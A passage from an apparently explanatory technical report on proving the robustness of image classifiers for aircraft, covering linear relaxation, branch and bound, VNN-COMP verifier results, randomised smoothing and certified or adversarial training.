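If each input may range from 0.2 to 0.8, the second ReLU receives anything from −0.1 to 1.1. It is off for some inputs and on for others, so no single linear expression describes it. The verifier can instead enclose it between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

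αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Researchers call this a linear relaxation. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For the second neuron, it gives

h2 ≤ 11/12 × (x1 + x2 − 0.4).

Substituting this into the margin gives a lower bound of (x1 + x2)/12 + 1/6. The bound is smallest when both inputs are 0.2. Its value there is 0.2, which is also the margin's true minimum. Interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of −0.9.

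CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its linear bounds until only the inputs remain. It is equivalent to DeepPoly, according to MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. Ducoffe notes that working backwards is more accurate than working forwards, and at best takes about as much computation as a gradient. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope α of each lower linear bound to make the final bound as high as possible.

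### Splitting the problem into cases

In some networks, even the best straight lines are too loose. Consider a second network, whose inputs may each range from 0 to 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

margin = h1 − h2 + 0.1

h1 is never smaller than h2, so the margin never falls below 0.1. But both neurons may be on or off, and the best bound from linear relaxation is −0.15.

Branch and bound solves this by treating the two states of a neuron separately. If x1 + x2 is at most 0.5, both neurons are off and the margin is 0.1. If the sum is at least 0.5, the first neuron is on and h1 is x1 + x2 − 0.5. The second neuron's input then has a narrower range, which lowers the neuron's upper line to 2/3 × (x1 + x2 − 0.5). The margin is therefore at least (x1 + x2 − 0.5)/3 + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete.

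Larger networks may need many splits. With 50 uncertain neurons, there could be up to 2^50 cases, about a million billion. The verifier drops a case as soon as its bound is positive, so it often examines far fewer. When a network has only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges can work better than splitting neurons.

A developer can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser by using a mixed-integer encoding. Each uncertain ReLU gets a switch δ that must be 0 or 1. With z for the ReLU's input and h for its output, the conditions are

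h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces h to equal z, and setting δ = 0 forces h to be zero. The optimiser then searches for the lowest margin. If it finishes, it returns the exact minimum and an input that produces it, so the developer gets either a proof or a counterexample. The search becomes too slow for large networks. Tight values of l and u speed it up, so some verifiers calculate them with α-CROWN first.

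### Why verification is hard in the worst case

In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who built an early verifier called Reluplex, showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Even a network with one hidden layer can be hard to verify, because verifying it can amount to solving a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode a logical formula in such a network. Each input stands for a statement that may be true (1) or false (0). Half of the network computes whether the formula holds, and the other half rules out inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output never reaches a certain value is then the same as proving that the formula has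 no solution.

The theorem rules out a verifier that is always fast, always right and never answers "unknown", unless every other problem of this kind also has a fast solution. A particular runway detector may still be easy to verify. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 hidden puzzles, which had up to 100 variables, with a time limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle. Linear relaxation avoids the difficulty by allowing "unknown" as an answer.

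### How large a network can current tools verify?

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. It grew from 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools and 24 regular sets in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a perturbation set, a required output and a time limit. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

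That figure is a poor guide to image classifiers, because 1,080 of the problems came from two small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. The table shows the winner's results on five other sets.

| Network | Weights | Input values | Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 0 |
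| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movement of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | One pixel up to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 1 brightness step per value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | Limits of 1 to 15 per value | 0 | 36 | 9 |

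The tools have become much faster at solving the collision avoidance problems. When Katz and colleagues first ran these problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

A network with more weights can be easier to verify than one with fewer. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and each kind needs its own bounds. A larger perturbation set also makes verification harder, because it leaves more neurons uncertain.

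No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The sign networks use simplified weights so that they can run on small processors, and the best one classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. The test covered only nine photographs, each with five sizes of change, so it does not show how often such networks are unstable.

The shares in the table also depend on how the designers chose the problems. For the transformers, they removed pictures that were easy to verify and pictures for which an attack had found an adversarial example. Ladner and colleagues report a more representative test of six classifiers that developers had trained to be easier to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network, α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided overall and 14.3% for the worst network. It proved that this network's classifications were correct and stable for 60.3% of the pictures,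 so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%.

### Can a proof be wrong?

A verifier may contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These counts include missing counterexamples and counterexamples that failed the organisers' checks. Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no recorded errors, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months.

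False proofs are more dangerous than false counterexamples because they are harder to detect. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs have no equally simple check. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks because nobody had found a counterexample. But the problem set's designers had already removed most of the pictures with adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not reveal false proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other problems, so its extra proofs should not be assumed correct.

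An aircraft maker could reduce this risk by using two independent verifiers. Some tools can also write out each step of a proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Two computers can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network on the same picture.

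If the margin is close to zero, such a difference can change the label. The 2026 competition judged counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. This made the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still differ on another system. One of the tools, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other tools, a developer can require the proven margin to exceed the largest possible rounding error, not just zero.

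The same idea helps when developers convert a network for an aircraft's computer. If the conversion changes each score by at most d anywhere in the perturbation set, the margin falls by at most 2d, because the winning score can drop by d while another rises by d. A network with a proven margin of 0.3 therefore keeps its label if d is below 0.15. The developer still has to prove that bound for every picture in the set, which is a verification problem involving both networks. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe such problems. Without that proof, the developer has to verify the installed network directly.

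Some proofs cover only a simplified network that nobody would install, and they do not apply to the original. One problem set uses a version of the object detector YOLO in which a much smaller network replaces most of the original to make verification easier. The transformers in the table are also unusually shallow and narrow, and their designers changed how they normalise data between layers.

### Proofs for aircraft networks

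EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace tested formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023. They applied the methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings from sensor readings, so that ground staff can plan maintenance. EASA linked the project to its objectives on the stability of the training procedure and of the trained model. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the methods provided concrete evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but need further development before they can handle larger networks.

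Collins also contributed three bearing-life networks to VNN-COMP, with 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs. In some of the 62 problems, 2 to 16 of the inputs can vary by 5% to 40%. Others check whether the estimate moves in the right direction when the readings change. In 2026, seven tools solved all the problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Current tools can evidently handle networks of this size, but these networks have far fewer inputs than a camera image has pixel values.

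Airbus has verified an even smaller network. The network estimates 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, as a fast substitute for a slower engineering calculation (a surrogate model). Ducoffe describes a test of 1,000 data points in which the loads could vary by 5% and each stress had to stay within set limits. The engineers first ran an attack, then applied CROWN to the points where the attack had failed, and used a mixed-integer optimiser for any points that CROWN could not settle. About 45% of the points were unstable.

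The attack alone had found all of these failures, and few points were left for the slow optimiser. The proofs showed that the other points had no hidden failures.

The most detailed aviation results for camera images come from *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Hebrew University and Airbus. The network classifies small greyscale pictures taken from a taxiing aircraft as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly. Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

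The researchers tested three kinds of change. Noise could alter each pixel independently, a brightness change shifted all pixels by the same amount, and a contrast change scaled each pixel's difference from a fixed grey. To verify stability under brightness changes, they added one extra input to the network that feeds equally into every pixel, so the verifier had to cover one number instead of 1,024.

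| Change | Largest size | Proved stable | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 10% | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 50% | 839 | 306 | 0 |

In the noise and brightness rows, the sizes of the changes are on the 0-to-1 scale. These rows cover 1,097 pictures because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time. Noise of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, close to the 11-step box worked out earlier for camera noise. At this size, the result remained unknown for nearly half the pictures, although the researchers allowed more than six hours for each query.

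Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. The difference results partly from how they defined the changes, because the noise box of size 0.05 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.05. Stability under noise could therefore never be better than stability under brightness changes of the same size.

### Verifying the box around a runway

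For an object detector, the verifier has to show that the predicted box keeps enough overlap with the correct one. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) first use a standard verifier to find a range for each of the predicted box's four edges, then calculate the smallest overlap that those ranges allow.

Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box may be up to 10 pixels off. The worst case is a box of 80 by 80 pixels inside the correct one, with an overlap of 0.64. If the verifier uses interval arithmetic to bound the shared area and the total area separately, it gets a lower bound of only 0.36, because it combines the smallest shared area with the largest predicted box, although no single box has both. If the minimum overlap is 0.5, this bound is too low to prove that the detector is stable, even though its overlap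 never falls below 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues showed that the true minimum always occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, so a program has to check at most 16 boxes. This second step is quick even for a large detector, but finding the ranges is difficult. Their runway detector was a small network that took 256-by-256-pixel images. They tested it on 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, with noise of up to 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is half a brightness step, the smallest change a normal image file can store. They also tested brightness changes of up to 5 steps.

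### From chosen pictures to ranges of positions

The gaps between verified pictures are large. In VNN-COMP's indoor camera problems, each proof covers movement of about 0.01 mm in either direction, so covering one metre along a single axis would take about 50,000 proofs.

Another set of VNN-COMP problems uses a generator network to draw the view from a taxiing aircraft, based on its sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The designers connected this generator to the network that steers the aircraft, so the verifier had only four inputs to cover. Nine tools solved all 60 problems, proving in 59 cases that the steering output stayed within set limits throughout a range of positions and headings. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can draw, so they do not apply to a real camera's view of a wet taxiway if it looks different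 from those pictures.

A developer can also calculate the camera image from the scene's geometry. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) placed a mathematical model of the camera in front of a landing network. This let them verify the network over aircraft positions instead of pixel values. The camera model still has to match the real camera and runway closely enough for the proof to apply.

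*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) replaces the trained network with a calculation based on the known shape of a target, such as the markings on a runway. The calculation finds all the camera positions and angles that could have produced a given picture. Before the flight, a program divides the possible positions and angles into thousands of boxes and works out which pixels could light up for each. During the approach, it discards every box that does not match the picture and narrows down the rest.

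The calculated set contained the true position and angles in all 100 simulated landing pictures and in all 138 real pictures of a road-vehicle sign. For the simulated landings, it took up on average 0.16% to 0.64% of the original range's volume, depending on the markings. Because the range has six dimensions, a set with 0.16% of the volume would still span about a third of the range in each dimension if it had shrunk equally in all of them. The results were tighter close to the runway, where the markings look larger.

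Each landing picture took two to three seconds to process on a laptop, and an airliner on approach travels at least 150 metres in that time. The guarantee holds only if the target is clearly visible, the camera registers its edges reliably and noise affects no more than a set number of pixels. Fog can obscure the target, so the system would need another way to detect when the guarantee no longer holds.

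## What does voting over noisy copies guarantee?

Verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer, and they often run out of time on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because it does not depend on what is inside the network. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and has the network label them all. The label with the most votes becomes the answer. If it wins by enough, a theorem guarantees that no small change to the picture can alter the answer.

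### From votes to a radius

Researchers had already proved weaker guarantees for this method when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on the 0-to-1 scale. Let p_A be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner after every change with an L2 size below

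R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and at least 99% of noisy copies get the label "runway". The runner-up then has at most 1%, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the radius is about 1.16, or 297 brightness steps. An attacker could reach this distance by changing 1,000 pixel values by about 9 steps each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture by about 0.76 steps each. The smallest change an image file can store is larger than 0.76 steps.

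Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to the nearest error, but their prediction is exact only if the decision boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues obtained a guarantee by changing the classifier so that it votes over noisy copies of the picture. Their theorem covers the result of the vote, not the network's answer to a single clean picture, so it does not apply if a developer certifies the vote but the aircraft runs the network once per frame without noise.

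To see why the theorem holds for any network, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The network mislabels 1% of the copies in the old cloud, and the attacker wants those errors to be as common as possible in the new one. The further a noisy copy lies in the direction of the move, the more its probability rises. The most harmful network would therefore place all its errors at that end, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For this network, the winning label's share of the votes falls to

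Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number stays below z. The share is 91% after a move of 0.5, 63% after 1.0 and 50% after 1.16. Every other network with 1% errors keeps at least as large a share.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Since the theorem makes no assumptions about the network, a developer can apply it to a large transformer or to a network installed with rounded weights.

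### How many copies does a certificate need?

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to find the likely winner, then 100,000 fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. They assume the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The number of copies limits the radius even for a perfect network. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.007%, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8 times the noise level, or 1.9 for a σ of 0.5. A million copies would raise the limit only to about 4.3 times the noise level.

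A developer can get a larger radius with stronger noise, but noise also hides the object. A σ of 0.5 is 127 brightness steps per value. Networks trained only on clean pictures do badly under so much noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. Their voting classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly with a σ of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

High-resolution pictures can withstand more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter, so an object in a 224-pixel picture stays visible under about four times as much noise as one in a 56-pixel picture. The guaranteed change per pixel value therefore need not shrink as resolution rises.

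### Removing the noise first

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cleaned each noisy copy before classifying it. They cleaned the copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures, and classified them with an existing classifier. They retrained neither model. The table shows the certified accuracy of both methods on ImageNet.

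| L2 radius | Brightness steps per value, if spread evenly | Network trained on noisy pictures (2019) | Denoiser and classifier (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 49% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 37% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 13.1% |

The best earlier method had reached 57.0% at a radius of 0.5. Part of the gain may come from the classifier, which was trained on more data than the earlier ones. At a radius of 3.0, another earlier method beat the denoiser, reaching 23.4%. A plausible reason is that a denoiser has to fill in details hidden by heavy noise and may produce a different object.

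Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to recognise noisy pictures directly. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher than the 2022 method's on average and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii, and it used 85 times less computation.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) chose the noise level separately for each picture, since some objects remain visible under more noise than others. An attacker might try to change the chosen level, so a separate vote selects it and has its own radius. The guarantee extends to the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, the method brought gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and used about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

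Large radii are still hard to certify, which is a problem for a safety requirement. The earlier L2 limit for camera noise of 2 brightness steps was 780 steps, a radius of 3.06. With 100,000 copies, a developer would need a σ of at least 0.8 to reach it, and even the 23.4% method would fail to certify most ImageNet photographs at that radius. A runway classifier with four classes instead of 1,000 might do much better.

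### What would it cost in a vehicle or aircraft?

A developer can certify test pictures on the ground, where time matters less. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 of them. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) measured 27 seconds per picture on four data-centre GPUs.

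The aircraft still has to run a vote on every frame. A vote of 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, during which an airliner on approach travels about 10 metres. If the system also had to calculate a radius for each frame from 100,000 copies, a camera recording 30 frames per second would require 3 million network evaluations per second.

A safety requirement fixes the necessary radius in advance, which can reduce the number of copies needed. If all copies agree, 40 are enough to guarantee a radius equal to the noise level, allowing a 0.1% chance of error, and about 300 are enough for twice the noise level. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes several attempts to reach a given radius with as few copies as possible.

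Other researchers try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the network near each picture with a linear approximation and is almost ten times faster. A developer making a safety claim would have to show that errors in the approximation cannot invalidate the radius. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the votes in one pass, then corrects its predictions using a calibration set. Such corrections normally assume that new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, which may not be true in unusual weather.

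The vote may also produce no answer, because Cohen and colleagues' program abstains when the result is too close to name the winner reliably. With 100 copies, if only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 67. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the guaranteed radius. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a change of 1.1 could reduce the winner's true share to 55%. A vote of 100 copies would then abstain about 99% of the time, and the aircraft would lose its runway detection even though the label had not flipped. A developer can allow for this by counting only the distance within which the winner keeps at least 80% of the votes, so that 100 copies almost always give an answer. This reduces the usable radius from 1.16 to 0.74.

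Finally, the certificate may be wrong, because the sampled copies may be unusually favourable. An allowed error rate of 0.1% permits up to 10 false certificates among 10,000 pictures, or one every 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering the error rate would take many more copies. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a workshop abstract, also calls probabilistic guarantees insufficient for safety-critical scenarios.

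The small chance that a certificate is wrong is a weaker objection than it sounds. If all 100,000 copies agree, reducing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8 to 3.5 times the noise level, and using three times as many copies would restore the original radius. Aviation authorities already accept very small failure probabilities elsewhere in an aircraft, and a deterministic proof can also be wrong if the verifier has a bug. Computing time and lost accuracy seem to be larger obstacles.

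### Voting over light, angle and camera position

Safety requirements rarely limit the L2 size of a change, but a developer can vote over copies altered in the way the requirement describes, such as by making each one brighter or darker by a random amount. The same formula then gives a limit on the change in brightness. If the random amount has a standard deviation of 40% of the full range, winning about 84% of the votes guarantees the label for every shift of up to 40%. A 40% shift moves each pixel value by 102 steps, an L2 size of 155. The guarantee can cover such a large change because brightness is a single number, while pixel noise varies in 150,528 directions.

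In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to several kinds of change. They tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of these photographs correctly.

| Change | Voting classifier, no change | Voting classifier, certified | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
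| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Change of size, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

For changes in brightness, voting prevents most of the failures and lowers accuracy only slightly. But for changes in size, the ordinary network did better under attack than the voting classifier, which scored 36.4% in the same test. The ordinary network's score is only an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it. Even so, a developer who uses voting to get a guarantee could end up with a worse classifier.

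Rotation is harder because two rotations do not combine exactly. Brightening a picture by 10 steps and then by 20 is the same as brightening it by 30. But rotating it by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30, because the rotated pixels no longer line up with the grid and the program has to blend neighbouring values (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2020). Li and colleagues deal with this by sampling closely spaced angles, voting over pixel noise at each, and checking that the L2 radius covers the pictures in between. The method took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet picture. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to pixelation and more kinds of blur, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes.

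Changes in brightness and contrast are close to what a camera requirement would specify. The simple fog described earlier combines the two, lowering contrast by up to 30% and adding up to 60 brightness steps, or 24% of the range. Li and colleagues certified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs for combined changes of up to 40% in each, which covers this fog but not fog that thickens with distance. On the strongest artificial weather and camera faults in ImageNet-C, one of their networks classified only 21.9% of pictures correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for one trained with a method that gives no guarantee.

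Their brightness guarantee also ignores saturation. A real camera caps pixel values at 255, which erases detail in the brightest areas. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) comes closer to real camera conditions by certifying robustness to gamma correction, an adjustment similar to a change of exposure, and by accounting for the errors from rounding to a limited number of colour levels.

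For a moving vehicle, the most relevant guarantee is one stated in metres and degrees of camera movement. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, voted over views of a simulated room from 1,000 random camera positions. With 99% confidence for each picture, they certified 81.7% of 120 test views for camera movement of up to 10 cm forwards or backwards. Without movement, the better of their two voting classifiers was right for 86.7%. For a roll of up to 7 degrees, they certified 88.3%. Kaulen and colleagues describe deterministic proofs on the same collection of rooms that cover movement of only about 0.01 mm.

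The experiments varied one direction of movement or rotation at a time. The program also has to draw the scene from positions the camera never occupied, so it needs a detailed three-dimensional model of everything in view. An airport can supply a model of its runway, but not of a vehicle that has just driven onto it. In a small test with a real robot arm, voting over 10 views improved accuracy under camera movement by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, but Hu and colleagues did not calculate certificates for that test.

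A year later, the same team reduced the number of views needed. In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) voted over pixel noise at evenly spaced camera positions and reported about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected frames. One version works from a single frame's depth information, which a vehicle could measure with two cameras. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) instead pursues a deterministic proof for camera motion and tries it on a runway classifier, but describes the general problem as open.

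These results are for classifiers. A vehicle also needs an object detector, and may combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *COMMIT* (2024) points out that the two sensors need different kinds of noise, and that existing smoothing theorems give no lower limit on the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes. It adapts smoothing to such combined systems for changes such as rotating or shifting an object.

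## How stable can training make a classifier, and at what cost?

A developer whose network fails a stability test can retrain it to make its labels harder to flip. They can train it on the most harmful pictures an attack finds, penalise it wherever a simple verifier cannot prove that its label is stable, or limit how fast its scores can change as the picture changes. So far, all of these methods usually lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

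### Training on the worst pictures an attack finds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each picture x with the most harmful version in its perturbation set S. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a min-max problem:

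min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)],

where y is the correct label and δ is the change to the picture. The attacker chooses the change that makes the loss largest for the current weights. The developer chooses the weights for which this largest loss is smallest on average.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD, the many-step attack described earlier. Madry, Makelov and colleagues established this approach in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). One round of training works as follows:

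1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Run PGD on each picture against the current weights. Bartoldson and colleagues take 10 steps of 2/255 each, within a limit of 8/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and change the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the weights have changed.

Bartoldson and colleagues use a variant called TRADES. It penalises the network for mislabelling the original picture and adds a second penalty for scoring the altered picture differently from the original. The developer decides how much accuracy to give up for stability by setting the weight of the second penalty.

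Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a round of training with a 10-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training. A single-step attack would need much less computation, but training can then collapse. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 12/255 classified 80.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but none under AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks. A developer who checked only accuracy on unaltered pictures would not notice the collapse. Networks trained with two modified single-step methods classified 30.2% and 32.1% correctly under AutoAttack.

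### Training on what a verifier can prove

Adversarial training does not make a network easy to verify. In the two-neuron network worked through earlier, the margin was 0.3 for every allowed input, but interval arithmetic could only show that it stayed above −0.1. Adversarial training would calculate the loss from the margin of 0.3 found by an attack. Certified training instead calculates the loss from −0.1 and adjusts the weights until interval arithmetic can show that the margin is positive.

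Interval bounds are loose. According to De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tighter bounds have nonetheless generally produced worse networks, because they change less smoothly as the weights change. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) states that interval bounds are at the core of all recent leading methods.

Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy, so current methods combine them with attacks. One of them, CC-IBP, uses the margin

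(1 − α) × (margin under attack) + α × (proved margin).

In the example, an α of 0.5 gives 0.1 and an α of 0.01 gives 0.296. De Palma used an α of 0.01 for CIFAR-10 changes of up to 2/255 and 0.5 for changes of up to 8/255. De Palma also trained each network to match the internal activations of an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change | Training | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Proved |
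|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (teacher) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The last column covers the first 500 test pictures, with up to 600 seconds of verification for each. For the adversarially trained network at 2/255, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%. Certified training removes most of this uncertainty, but the resulting network withstands slightly fewer attacks than its teacher. At 8/255, it also loses 23 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A developer who needs proofs therefore has to accept worse results in every other test in the table.

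These results may be slightly optimistic, because De Palma followed earlier work in tuning the training settings on the evaluation pictures.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a classifier's margin has a Lipschitz constant of K, no input change smaller than the margin divided by K can flip the label.

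The four-pixel classifier from earlier scores "dog" 377.15 higher than "ship". The differences between its dog and ship weights are 1.5, 1.05, 1.9 and 0.3, and their L2 length is 2.66. Each brightness step of L2 distance can reduce the margin by at most 2.66, so "ship" cannot overtake "dog" within 142 steps. The same calculation for "cat" gives 149 steps, so the label is guaranteed to stay "dog" for any change with an L2 length of up to 142 steps.

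According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), computing this guarantee takes a single forward pass, which the network already performs to label an image. The guarantee requires no search or voting, so an aircraft could compute one for every frame.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers in a deep network gives a valid K, but often one that is far too large. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million, even if no real change grows that much. Designers therefore build layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Such a network cannot react strongly to a small detail, even a useful one. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that designers can explicitly control the balance between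 accuracy and stability in these networks.

*LipNeXt* scaled this design up to two billion weights. On ImageNet, one version classified 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an L2 radius of 0.14. Another version, trained for a radius of 1, classified 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius. Even a radius of 1 is small for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, because the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 on the change to each colour value allows changes with an L2 size of up to 6.1.

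On CIFAR-10, the L2 results are easier to compare with De Palma's. With extra generated training pictures, *LipNeXt* certified 55.8% at a radius of 0.42, which covers every change of up to 1.9 brightness steps per value. De Palma proved 64.6% on the full test set at 2 steps, but the *LipNeXt* network was more accurate on unaltered pictures, at 92.7% against 81.6%.

### The current records

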